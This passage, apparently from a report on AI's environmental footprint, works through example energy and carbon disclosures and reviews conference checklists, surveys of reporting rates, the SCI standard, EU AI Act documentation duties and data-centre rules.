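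The same paper proposes a rule for choosing a model, the "Smallest Model that Achieves the Job". Researchers find the most accurate candidate and keep every model whose accuracy is lower by no more than the combined uncertainty, √(u₁² + u₂²), where u₁ and u₂ are the uncertainties of the two accuracies. They then choose the model that needs the fewest resources to run.

This rule can favour a weaker model if the evaluation is imprecise. Suppose a large model scores 90 per cent and a small one 87 per cent. If each score has an uncertainty of 1 point, the combined uncertainty is 1.4 points and the small model fails. If a smaller test raises each uncertainty to 3 points, the combined uncertainty is 4.2 points and the same model passes. Authors who use the rule need to report the size of the test.

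#### Fairness

Any score that uses local emissions penalises researchers whose grid is carbon-intensive. Mozafari acknowledges this, as do McGinness and colleagues, and Hershcovich and colleagues advise reviewers not to judge a paper's quality by its climate card. Henderson and colleagues suggest that conferences instead award badges to papers that show a significant effort to reduce their impact, without punishing heavy computation. They point to a psychology journal where the share of articles reporting open data rose from 3 to 39 per cent one year after it introduced badges.

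### A complete disclosure for the example run

None of the templates covers everything a reader needs, so the statement below combines their fields with those from earlier sections. It assumes that development took half as many GPU-hours as the final run, as in the OLMo project, and used the same energy per GPU-hour. The 10 per cent uncertainty is another invented input.

> Training a dense transformer with 3 billion parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens took 240 hours on 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs (80 GB). The GPUs used 16-bit arithmetic and averaged 40% of their peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, calculated from tokens per second. Development covers experiments, failed runs and evaluation. The figures exclude data preparation and use after release. IT energy is estimated (±10%) from an average draw of 0.85 kW per GPU, including the host. PUE was 1.2. The local grid averaged 400 g CO2e/kWh (consumption-based,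 direct emissions). Contracts, matched annually, covered 80% of the electricity, and the residual mix was 450 g CO2e/kWh. Water consumption was 1.0 L/kWh of IT energy on site and 3 L/kWh of total electricity off site. Emissions from hardware manufacture are based on 250 kg CO2e per GPU, including its share of the server, spread over four years of continuous use. They exclude storage, network equipment and the building. No figure includes offsets.

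| | Final run | Development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.2 × 10²² FLOP | Not counted | – |
| GPU-hours | 15,360 | 7,680 | 23,040 |
| IT energy | 13,056 kWh | 6,528 kWh | 19,584 kWh |
| Total electricity | 15,667 kWh | 7,834 kWh | 23,501 kWh |
| Location-based emissions | 6.3 t CO2e | 3.1 t CO2e | 9.4 t CO2e |
| Market-based emissions | 1.4 t CO2e | 0.7 t CO2e | 2.1 t CO2e |
| Water, on site | 13,056 L | 6,528 L | 19,584 L |
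| Water, off site | 47,000 L | 23,500 L | 70,500 L |
| Hardware manufacture | 110 kg CO2e | 55 kg CO2e | 165 kg CO2e |

A real statement would also include the grid zone, dates, sources and the name of any base model. For a released model, it would include the energy per 1,000 output tokens.

**Computing.** These details let readers convert GPU-hours into operations and check the result. Utilisation also helps show whether hardware was often idle. Dainelli and colleagues cite measurements in which the weather model Aurora reached 37.2 per cent of an H100's peak speed and GraphCast, another weather model, reached 1.03 per cent. In another case, researchers reorganised their data files to reduce GPU idle time and projected that a full training run would take 1.3 hours instead of 54. A reader who saw only the GPU-hours could mistake the slower version for a harder problem.

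**Electricity and carbon.** The electricity total lets readers compare papers using the same reference grid, and PUE separates the building's efficiency from the computing's. The grid zone and dates let readers check the carbon factor or replace it with a better one. The two emissions totals separate the effect of the local grid from that of the laboratory's electricity contracts.

**Water and manufacture.** On-site and off-site water have separate rows because they may come from different rivers. Manufacture adds about 8 per cent to the market-based total but a much smaller percentage to the location-based total, so leaving it out matters more for laboratories that buy clean power.

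**Boundary.** The final-run column lets readers compare a paper with the many that report only the final run, and the development column shows what those papers omit, which can be a large share. Dainelli and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs accounted for only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. A list of exclusions keeps readers from assuming that a missing item is zero.

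**Uncertainty.** An error range shows which differences between papers are too small to be meaningful. At ±10 per cent, totals of 6.3 and 6.6 tonnes are indistinguishable. The direction of the error matters too. Chiu gives CodeCarbon's accuracy as ±20 per cent, but the tool consistently read low in Fischer's tests against a socket meter, so authors who use it should say that the true figure is probably higher.

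### A shorter form for a one-GPU project

The full statement is too much work for a student with one GPU. *FAIR+S* (2026), a study of a framework for sustainable research data and software, reports that uncertainty about boundaries and the extra work both discourage reporting. It recommends a small set of core metrics, automated tools, and default estimates for researchers who cannot measure directly. For an invented project on a desktop computer, three sentences are enough:

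> All experiments together took 50 hours on one Nvidia RTX 4090 in a desktop computer, including 10 hours for the final run. A plug meter recorded 25 kWh. At the local grid's annual average of 400 g CO2e/kWh, this electricity use emitted about 10 kg CO2e, excluding hardware manufacture.

The GPU model and hours let readers judge whether the electricity figure is plausible. The meter reading lets them recalculate the emissions for another grid, and the separate time for the final run shows how much of the work was experimentation. The statement needs no PUE because the computer is not in a data centre. For a rented H100, the student could instead use the example run's averages of 0.85 kilowatts and a PUE of 1.2, which give 51 kWh and about 20 kg for the same 50 hours. The student should then label the result an estimate.

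Students can leave out water and market-based emissions, because they rarely have the data and the amounts are small. At 3 litres per kilowatt-hour, generating the desktop's electricity would consume about 75 litres. The template should keep the note about manufacture, because a desktop computer often sits unused, which spreads its manufacturing emissions over fewer hours of use. If making it emitted 250 kg and its owner runs it for 1,000 hours a year over four years, this project's share is about 3 kg, nearly a third of the emissions from its electricity.

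## What conferences ask for and what papers report

Most AI research appears in the proceedings of a few large conferences, so their submission rules shape what authors report. Three of the main conferences now ask what hardware a paper's experiments used, and two of them also expect the computing time. None of the three requires an energy or carbon figure, and few authors volunteer one.

### The rules in 2026

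NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, makes every author complete a checklist of 16 questions and rejects papers without review if they lack it. Question 8 is about computing. Authors should name the type of processor, its memory and whether it belonged to an internal cluster or a cloud provider. They should also give the compute for each run, estimate the total, and disclose whether the whole project needed more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of failed runs.

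Authors must answer the question, but they may answer "No" instead of supplying the information if they give a justification of a sentence or two. The conference tells them that this is generally not grounds for rejection, and reviewers get much the same advice in the NeurIPS handbook. Reviewers still treat the checklist as one factor in their assessment, so a poor answer could count against a paper. The instructions are inconsistent about "N/A". The general ones allow it when information is unavailable, while those for question 8 reserve it for papers without experiments.

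Emissions come up only indirectly, in Question 9, which asks whether the research conforms to the conference's Code of Ethics. Under the code, researchers should consider whether their work will harm the environment, for instance by producing large amounts of greenhouse gases, but they can answer yes to Question 9 without calculating their emissions.

Conferences on natural language processing (NLP) run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) share a reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review. Item C1 of its *Responsible NLP Research checklist* covers the number of parameters, the total computational budget (such as GPU-hours) and the computing infrastructure. Under the guidance, the budget should include all experiments, not only the final runs, and an estimate is better than nothing. This is stricter than the NeurIPS wording, which lets authors disclose that there were other experiments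 without saying how much computing they took.

A justified "No" is acceptable here too, but ACL Rolling Review rejects submissions without review if they systematically give neither the information nor a reason. Under the policy in its *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the conferences also publish the completed checklist with each accepted paper. The checklist lists environmental impact only as one example of a potential risk that authors might discuss.

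In 2026, CVPR, the leading computer-vision conference, required every author to submit a Compute Reporting Form. Only the hardware section and a final verification were compulsory, and CVPR said these took about five minutes. Optional sections covered the computing needed for the main result, the total for development including failed attempts, and detailed training logs. CVPR later clarified that authors could withhold computational data altogether if they gave a reason, such as lack of time or commercial secrecy.

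Reviewers never saw the form, and it had no effect on acceptance. Authors who filled in the optional sections could win awards for efficiency or transparency, similar to the badges Henderson and colleagues had suggested. The organisers publish only anonymised, aggregated results, and they delete the link between each form and its paper six months after the conference. Readers can therefore use the results to study computing across the field, but not in a particular paper.

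| | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review | CVPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running time or GPU-hours | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Unreported experiments | Whether there were any | Included in the total | Optional |
| Energy or carbon | No | No | Not required |
| Authors may decline | Yes, with a justification | Yes, with a justification | Yes, with an explanation |
| Who sees the answers | Reviewers and readers | Reviewers and readers | Organisers |

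CVPR announced on 28 October that its programme committee had released a report on the data. In *61. CVPR 2026 Recap*, the blogger mlhonk describes the main result as a strong correlation between acceptance and the number of GPUs, and suggests that running more experiments gives researchers more chances to find something that works. Laboratories with more GPUs may also have more experienced authors, so the correlation doesn't show that extra GPUs get papers accepted.

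Even a perfect answer to the NeurIPS or ACL question leaves the carbon footprint largely unknown, because neither checklist includes where the computation ran. The example run and its development would emit about 0.5 tonnes on the Quebec grid and 17 tonnes on the Iowa grid listed by Lacoste and colleagues.

### How many papers report

The earliest survey is the one by Henderson and colleagues, who looked at 100 papers from NeurIPS 2019. Seventeen gave at least some measure of computing, one gave some measure of energy and none gave carbon, according to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. Three larger surveys cover more recent papers:

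| Survey | Papers | Computing | Energy | Carbon or environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | 100, NeurIPS 2019 | 17% | 1% | 0% |
| Chen and colleagues | ACL conferences, 2020 | about 30% name a GPU, 15% also give the number | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | ACL conferences, 2025 | 57% name a GPU, 49% also give the number | – | – |
| Chiu | 1,000, ICML 2025 | 57.3% | 9.0% | 5.9% |
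| McGinness and colleagues | 5,285, NeurIPS 2025 | about 40% | – | about 1% |

Of these, the survey by Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, has the best-documented checks. They collected 13,921 papers from three ACL conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used a language model to extract the type and number of GPUs. To test the model, they labelled 400 papers by hand. Two people independently labelled 120 of these, agreeing on the GPU model in 91 per cent of cases and on the number in 88 per cent. The language model scored 0.93 for GPU names and 0.88 for names and numbers together, on a scale where 1 means no omissions and no false entries.

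These percentages overstate how many papers a reader could use to estimate a footprint, because Chen and colleagues did not look for GPU-hours. A paper that says "we used eight A100s" counts as fully reported, whether the GPUs ran for an afternoon or a year. But the percentages may understate how often papers that used GPUs reported them, because they are shares of all papers, including any that used no GPU.

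Chiu compared papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) with Henderson and colleagues' sample of 100 papers from 2019. The share of papers reporting computing details more than tripled, while energy and carbon figures remained rare. The table may overstate the growth in carbon reporting. Henderson and colleagues' sample contained no carbon figures, but the true rate in 2019 could have been as high as about 3 per cent, so reporting may have only doubled.

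Chiu's conference presentation gives the share of papers with all three kinds of information as 1.8 per cent (18 papers) in the text but 1.4 per cent (14 papers) in the chart. Its opening also gives 1.8 per cent as the share that report a carbon footprint at all, but the chart shows 5.9 per cent.

At least 41 of the 59 papers with carbon data did not report both the electricity and the hardware used. This is surprising because carbon is normally calculated from electricity. Some authors may have copied a total from an online calculator without its inputs, so readers can't check it. The survey may also have counted papers that discuss carbon without giving a figure.

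### Why the surveys disagree

McGinness and colleagues had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about every paper in the main track of NeurIPS 2025. It found computing costs in about 40 per cent of them, compared with Chiu's 57.3 per cent for ICML in the same year. Different definitions could explain this gap. McGinness and colleagues asked whether the paper "reports the computational cost of its methods", and a paper that only names its GPU might fail that test. Chiu's category, "compute metadata", sounds broad enough to include such a paper. Both surveys may also include theoretical papers with no experiments.

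Differences in definition can't explain the gap in the last column. McGinness and colleagues accepted any paper that considered its carbon footprint or other environmental impacts, which should be easier to satisfy than a request for carbon data. Yet they found only about 1 per cent, or roughly 53 of 5,285 papers. Chiu found 59 in a sample less than a fifth the size. The two conferences may differ, but they draw on much the same researchers, so errors in reading the papers are a likelier cause.

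McGinness and colleagues' checks would not have caught such errors. They tried eight language models on 200 random papers and found that the five strongest agreed with one another over 90 per cent of the time. They then used the smallest of the five, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for the whole set. But if only 1 per cent of papers mention the environment, a sample of 200 contains about two of them. A model that always answered "No" to that question would be right for about 99 per cent of the sample and still miss both.

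They also tested whether Flash-Lite and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "Yes" at different rates, after allowing for the question and the paper, and found no significant difference. Two models could get this result by answering "Yes" equally often about different papers. Comparing the answers with human labels, as Chen and colleagues did, would have been more informative, especially if the labelled sample had included many papers known to report emissions.

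The true share of papers that report carbon is therefore uncertain, but even at the upper end of the range, which runs from about 1 to 6 per cent, the large majority do not report it.

### Disclosure by model developers

Conference rules don't apply to a company that announces a model in a blog post. Luccioni and colleagues used an Epoch AI database to examine 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025, and sorted them into three groups. Direct disclosure meant that the developer had published energy use or emissions, measured or estimated. Indirect disclosure meant that the developer had released the training compute or the model's weights, which outsiders could use to make an estimate. The third group contained models whose developers had disclosed nothing useful.

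No developer in the database published direct figures before 2019, and only 17 per cent of the models from 2010 to 2018 came with enough information for an indirect estimate. Disclosure improved until 2022, when 10 per cent of that year's models had direct figures, then fell. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models had no disclosure. Luccioni and colleagues attribute the decline to the spread of commercial, proprietary models after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

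The peak probably reflects only a few models. The database averages about 50 models a year, so unless 2022 was exceptional, 10 per cent is about five to ten models. Most of the fall in direct disclosure could therefore come from a handful of companies changing their minds. The shift towards no disclosure at all is better evidence of a trend because it involves many more models.

Luccioni and colleagues also looked at the 20 most popular models in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Only one, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, had direct figures, and three more had indirect information. Measured in tokens, 84 per cent of use went to models with no disclosure, 14 per cent to models with indirect disclosure and 2 per cent to Llama 3.3 70B. These shares leave out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini through the companies' own apps.

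Mistral and Google have since published the figures described earlier, but neither company gives readers a separate training footprint.

Smaller developers were not making up for the lack of reporting by large ones. In a 2023 study of 1,417 models on Hugging Face, Castaño found that the proportion of models with reported emissions had stalled. Reported emissions had fallen slightly over two years, which could mean that training had become more efficient or that the developers who reported had trained smaller models.

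### Did the checklists cause the rise?

Compute reporting rose while conferences were asking for it, but carbon reporting, which conferences mostly did not ask for, stayed rare. Authors may be reporting what the checklist covers, though several other explanations also fit this pattern.

The most direct evidence concerns the NLP Reproducibility Checklist, which the ACL conferences introduced in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 anonymous responses to the checklist and found evidence that authors reported more information, including on efficiency, after its introduction. The responses are self-reported, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the checklist's effect from that of other changes in those years. Dodge also had a stake in the result, because the checklist grew out of his earlier work.

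Chen and colleagues' data are harder to use for this purpose because they begin in 2020 and so give no clear baseline from before the checklist. Part of the rise since then could also come from a change in the research itself. For example, if 60 per cent of papers that use GPUs name them, and the share of papers that use GPUs rose from 50 to 75 per cent, the share of all papers that name a GPU would rise from 30 to 45 per cent without any change in reporting habits.

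Another comparison from the same data avoids this problem. Among papers that named a GPU, the share that also said how many were used rose from about half in 2020 to 86 per cent in 2025. The checklists may explain the increase, especially since ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021) introduced the current checklist partway through the period. But larger set-ups also became more common, and authors are more likely to state the number of GPUs when they used eight than when they used one.

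Chiu's comparison is weaker evidence because it is between one conference in 2019 and another in 2025. Effort is also a simpler explanation for why papers report computing details more often than carbon. Most authors can name their GPU from memory, but a carbon figure takes several more steps, so they might report it less often even if every checklist gave the two equal weight.

Some conferences have asked for energy or emissions figures. The 2021 *NLP Reproducibility Checklist* let authors give the computational budget, the average running time or an estimated energy cost, so they could satisfy the item with running time alone. The current ACL checklist no longer mentions energy cost. Dodge and colleagues wrote in 2022 that NeurIPS was requesting that submissions report their emissions, but that this was not yet the norm. Three years later, McGinness and colleagues found that hardly any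 NeurIPS papers reported emissions.

On Hugging Face, too, developers can enter emissions in a model's metadata, but most do not. This raises a concern about Chiu's proposal that conferences start with optional carbon fields and require full reporting only later, for large runs. Optional fields may help test a form, but there is little evidence that they change what most authors do.

NeurIPS requires authors to answer its question about computing, but only about 40 per cent of the 2025 papers gave a computing figure that McGinness and colleagues' model could find. Still, requiring every author to answer a specific question probably increases the reporting of facts they already know. Whether it would work for energy or carbon is unknown, because none of these venues requires either figure.

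A conference could test fairly easily whether asking authors about energy use leads more papers to report it. The NeurIPS programme chairs, who already run randomised experiments on the review process, could add an energy question to the submission form for a random half of authors and count how many papers in each half report a number for energy use. The question would have to be on the form because all authors use the same paper template.

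## Official standards and legal duties

An international standard defines how to calculate the carbon emissions of software, and European law requires some AI companies to record the electricity they use for training. Neither requires researchers to report a footprint in their papers, and the European records are confidential. Newer rules for data centres could help authors more directly, because operators have the figures that authors most often lack.

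### Software Carbon Intensity

An industry group, the Green Software Foundation, developed a measure called Software Carbon Intensity (SCI). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) ratified it in March 2024 as ISO/IEC 21031. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) gives the formula as:

SCI = (E × I + M) ÷ R

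E is the electricity used in kilowatt-hours, I is the carbon intensity of the local grid, and M is the software's share of the hardware's embodied emissions. R is the number of functional units, such as tokens or images, so the result is a rate in grams of CO2e per unit. A second formula gives the hardware share:

M = total hardware emissions × (time reserved ÷ expected lifespan) × (resources reserved ÷ resources available)

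The example run reserved eight whole servers for 240 hours. If making all eight emitted 16,000 kg and they last 35,040 hours, M is about 110 kg, the same as in the earlier calculation. Dividing by the whole lifespan means that manufacturing emissions for idle hours are not assigned to any run.

The standard settles several choices that authors would otherwise make themselves. Because I measures the carbon intensity of the local grid, neither renewable energy certificates nor offsets lower a company's score. Under the standard, Meta could not use its market-based figure of zero emissions for Llama 3.1. The electricity total must also include hardware that the software has reserved but is not using.

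Authors still have to choose between average and marginal grid factors, which can give very different scores. The Green Software Foundation acknowledges this problem, and also that hardware makers seldom publish the data needed to calculate M (embodied emissions) and that nobody has to verify a score. The score does not include water use.

The foundation has since extended SCI to AI, with separate boundaries for the provider and the consumer of a model. The provider's score covers creating the model, including data preparation, training and evaluation, while the consumer's score covers running it. This division avoids having to spread training emissions over an unknown number of requests, but it leaves no single figure for the whole life cycle.

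Providers can state their score per operation, per training token or per parameter. The table applies all three units to the final run of the example, and to two variations on it:

| | Emissions, including hardware | Per million training tokens | Per million parameters | Per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example run | 6.4 tonnes | 5.3 g | 2.1 kg | 290 g |
| Twice the tokens | 12.8 tonnes | 5.3 g | 4.3 kg | 290 g |
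| Twice the parameters, half the tokens | 6.4 tonnes | 10.6 g | 1.1 kg | 290 g |

Doubling the training data doubles the emissions, but two of the three scores stay the same. Making the model larger and training it on less data leaves the emissions unchanged but halves the score per parameter. A provider can therefore choose a unit that makes its emissions look lower. Providers of mixture-of-experts models can also choose which parameter count to divide by. If a model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, dividing by the total makes its score ten times better. The foundation advises providers to distinguish the two counts.

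For language models, the consumer's unit is a token processed, which can also be ambiguous. In the coding agent's log that Vartziotis and colleagues examined, 94.8 per cent of the tokens were cached text. Counting cached tokens as processed would make emissions per token look about 19 times lower than leaving them out.

A rate also doesn't show whether total emissions are growing. If a service halves its emissions per token but handles three times as many tokens, its score improves even though its total emissions rise by 50%. A paper that uses SCI should report E, I, M and R separately so that readers can calculate the total.

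### Work at the ITU, ISO and in Europe

No other international body has yet set a comparable formula for AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, published *Measuring what matters* (2025), a guide to assessing AI's environmental impact. It carries a disclaimer that its conclusions do not necessarily reflect the views of the ITU or its members, so it is guidance rather than an agreed standard. ISO and its sister body IEC have a technical report on the environmental sustainability of AI systems, ISO/IEC TR 20226, but technical reports are informative and set no requirements.

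European standards could have more force. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, the European Commission asks standards organisations to write detailed technical rules, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Arcep (2025), the French telecoms regulator, quotes the article's call for standards on reducing the energy that high-risk AI systems consume over their life cycle and on the "energy-efficient development" of general-purpose models. The Green Software Foundation describes the standards as covering the full life cycle of both, but the quoted text mentions only development for general-purpose models.

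Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states in *Energy and resource efficiency* that the standards organisations have not yet delivered these documents. The Commission has until August 2028 to report on their progress. Outsiders also find the drafting hard to follow. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised with the Commission the openness of the organisations that write the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

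### Who has to document energy use

Annex XI of the AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to include a model's "known or estimated energy consumption" in its technical documentation. If a provider does not know the consumption, it may estimate it from the computing resources it used. According to the Green Software Foundation, a provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to prepare their documents.

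Most academic work falls outside this duty. Article 2 of the Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research on a model before the model is placed on the market. The first exemption doesn't cover a model that a company also sells, even if some of the customers are researchers.

Releasing a research model to the public could end the exemption, but Article 53 contains another for open models. Providers do not have to keep this documentation if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The duty would probably not apply to the example model in any case, because its training compute is below the 10²³ operations that the Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model.

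### The Model Documentation Form

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that providers can follow to meet their duties under the Act, includes a *Model Documentation Form*. Four of its entries concern computing and energy. Providers give some of them in more detail to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, than to national authorities:

| Field | Version for the AI Office | Version for national authorities | Example run (AI Office version) |
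|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | Days elapsed and hardware days, to at least one significant figure | A range, such as less than 1 month | 10 days, 600 H100 days |
| Training compute | FLOP, to at least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | 2.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| Training energy | MWh, to at least two significant figures | The same | 16 MWh |
| Inference compute | FLOP for a task the provider describes, to at least two significant figures | The same | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for 100,000 tokens |

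A hardware day is one processor in use for a day. The example run took 640 hardware days, which a provider may round to 600. Rounding to one significant figure can change a total by up to about a third. For example, 151,000 and 249,000 both become 200,000.

The energy entry is more precise, but the form does not define what the provider should include. The example run's entry could be 13 MWh for the computing equipment, 16 MWh with the building's overhead, or 24 MWh with the development runs as well. Providers describe their method in a separate box, with a recommended length of 100 words, so an official who reads it can tell what the figure covers. But two companies can fill in the form correctly and report figures that are not comparable.

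The form has no fields for training location, PUE, water use or hardware manufacturing, so nobody can convert the entry to emissions.

For inference, the form requires the provider to pick a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and report how many floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. The Green Software Foundation describes this as a requirement to report energy consumption, but for text generation the operation count is a poor guide to electricity use.

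Few people will see a completed form. The AI Office must request the information, state the legal basis and purpose of the request, and ask only for what is strictly necessary. National authorities can obtain the information only through the AI Office, and both they and the Office must protect trade secrets. Companies that build products on the model receive other parts of the form without asking, but none of the four entries in the table. A researcher who fine-tunes a commercial model therefore gets no energy figure from its provider through the form.

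### The dispute over "N/A"

Providers may enter "N/A" for training energy if they cannot estimate it because a computing or hardware supplier has not given them critical information. They must then say what kind of information they lack. When the code appeared in July 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through its negotiation, called the exemption a major loophole and urged the Commission to close it when it assessed the code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*).

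The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. Lagodinsky then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Lagodinsky argues that the exemption contradicts the binding text of the Act and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

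The text of Annex XI strongly supports his position. When energy consumption is unknown, it lets providers estimate the figure from their computing resources, and it has no provision for leaving the figure out. Most providers could make this estimate from another entry on the same form. For the example run, 600 H100 days at 0.85 kilowatts per GPU come to 12,240 kWh of IT energy. Even if the provider knew only that the PUE was between 1.1 and 1.5, the total would be between about 13 and 18 MWh. The full calculation gives 15.7 MWh.

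The exemption makes more sense for a company that rents specialised chips from an owner who keeps their power draw secret, as Google did with the TPU v2 in 2019. That company could still give a wide range based on similar chips, which would give the AI Office more information than "N/A".

Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. In the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to respond to the complaint about energy reporting and explain why it believed it could not assess individual parts of the code. She also asked how it would decide whether to approve the code through an implementing act, a legal measure that would give the code general validity across the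 EU. Lagodinsky had suggested this so that the code would apply uniformly.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026. The outcome is stated in the title of the European Ombudsman's announcement, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). An ombudsman can't order the Commission to change its position, so closing the inquiry did not remove the exemption from the form.

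### The missing measurement method

The Commission could settle much of the dispute by defining how to measure a model's energy use. Article 53 lets it do so in a delegated act, a law that fills in technical details, and the instructions on the form apply only until it does. However, Irina Orssich, the Commission's head of AI policy, said that negotiators had discussed AI's energy consumption but that "it was hardly possible to measure it" (Euronews, 2024).

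In February 2026 the Commission gave the method a lower priority for the year, according to an internal document described in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). Two months later it opened a consultation, which ran until 15 May, for a study on measuring AI's energy use and emissions (MLex, *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption*, 2026). The Commission can gather evidence now and legislate later, but the two decisions make a binding method unlikely in the near future.

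The consultation was for organisations that develop or deploy AI, and for their suppliers. Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU* lists questions about how easily they can obtain data on training and inference, and which performance indicators would be suitable. Asking suppliers is sensible because they hold the information that, if unavailable, justifies an "N/A". Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* says the AI Office will publish a summary of the combined answers without quoting anyone.

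The study is also meant to help design an energy and emissions label for AI. MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Commission lacks a legal basis for such a label under the AI Act. A compulsory label would therefore need new legislation. A voluntary one could fit under Article 95, which encourages codes of conduct on matters including environmental sustainability.

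### Rules for data centres

Under European law, operators of data centres with significant energy use already report their energy performance and water use to a European database (European Commission, 2025). On 21 September 2026, the European Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which builds on this kind of reporting. Data centres will receive grades from A to G for energy efficiency, water use and clean power from the summer of 2027, according to *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Parliament and the Council had two months to examine the regulation first (Telecompaper, *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*).

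The European Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards for data centres. The consultation runs until 14 December, and the Commission plans to make a proposal in the second quarter of 2027 (European Commission, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). The supporting study started in early 2026 and will run for 24 months, so the proposal is due before the study ends.

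The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, argues that the EU's data centre rating scheme ignores engineering and geography (Peters, 2026, in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*). For example, a site in a hot climate needs more cooling than an equally well-run site in a cold one. The Commission presents the scheme as a way to compare data centres in the same region, which would limit this problem.

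Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, argues that the scheme reveals too little. A 2024 law prevents the Commission and national governments from releasing data for individual sites, so they publish only totals. In September 2026 the newsroom filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives people a right to environmental information. The newsroom objects that the label will show ratios instead of actual consumption. Stanciuc reports that the treaty's compliance committee was due to decide in November whether the complaint was admissible.

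The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), proposed by five senators, would require operators of AI data centres larger than 50 megawatts to report each year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on matters including electricity, PUE, water, electronic waste and "carbon intensity per task". The EPA would publish the reports, apart from confidential business information, and could fine operators who failed to submit one for six months. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would convene companies, researchers, local governments, Indian tribes and civil society to work out what methods and standards such reporting needs.

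The 50-megawatt threshold would exclude almost every university, since that is enough power for about 49,000 H100s at the example run's 1.02 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling. The duty would fall on whoever operates the building, so a company that trains a model on rented machines would not have to report. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

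### How facility data could reach a paper

A site's total consumption matters to its neighbours and to anyone planning the local grid or water supply, but an author needs to calculate the footprint of a single run. The researchers in the example know their GPU-hours and can estimate the power each GPU drew, but only the operator knows how efficiently the building used power and water during the run. Four items from the operator would complete the calculation: the PUE and WUE during the run, the grid zone, and the share of electricity covered by contracts, with the residual mix for the rest.

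None of these reveals the site's total electricity use, the figure operators most want to protect. The ratios that Lighthouse Reports considers inadequate for public scrutiny would therefore suit a research paper well, provided the public can see the numbers behind the grades. A letter grade alone gives only a range. If one grade covered PUEs from 1.2 to 1.4, the example run could have used anywhere from 15,667 to 18,278 kWh. A grade for clean power would be even less useful, because it can't replace the carbon intensity of the local grid.

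Location is the most useful item for a carbon figure, because authors who know the grid zone and the dates can look up the grid's carbon intensity themselves. Cloud customers often know only the region, which may contain several buildings with different cooling systems. In that case, the provider could publish a regional average weighted by each building's IT energy.

Until operators release such data, authors can make limited use of the official totals. Stanciuc cites Commission figures of 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity and just over 8 million cubic metres of water for Europe's data centres in 2025. Dividing the water by the electricity gives about 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate the example run would use about 6,000 litres on site, less than half the earlier figure of 13,056 litres. The totals come from incomplete data, and the water total may measure withdrawal rather than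 consumption. The rate is therefore a rough default for a European site whose operator will not disclose its own WUE.

Better facility data would replace the default PUEs in software tools. Cloud providers could supply it by printing the PUE, WUE and grid zone on the invoice, next to the GPU-hours. The data would not correct a poor estimate of the GPUs' power or show how many failed runs came before the final one.

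## The case for and against routine disclosure

Researchers who want every paper to report its footprint appeal mainly to scientific standards. On a conference poster, Chiu calls for disclosure in the name of "scientific completeness, not activism". Critics object to the quality of the figures, the way readers use them and the work of producing them, and some doubt that a typical paper's footprint matters at all.

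### Claims of efficiency

Chiu mainly argues that authors who call a method efficient must specify what it is efficient at. Many papers base the claim on a lower operation count, which is a poor guide to electricity use across different designs. This is a strong reason for authors to measure electricity use whenever they claim that a method saves resources.

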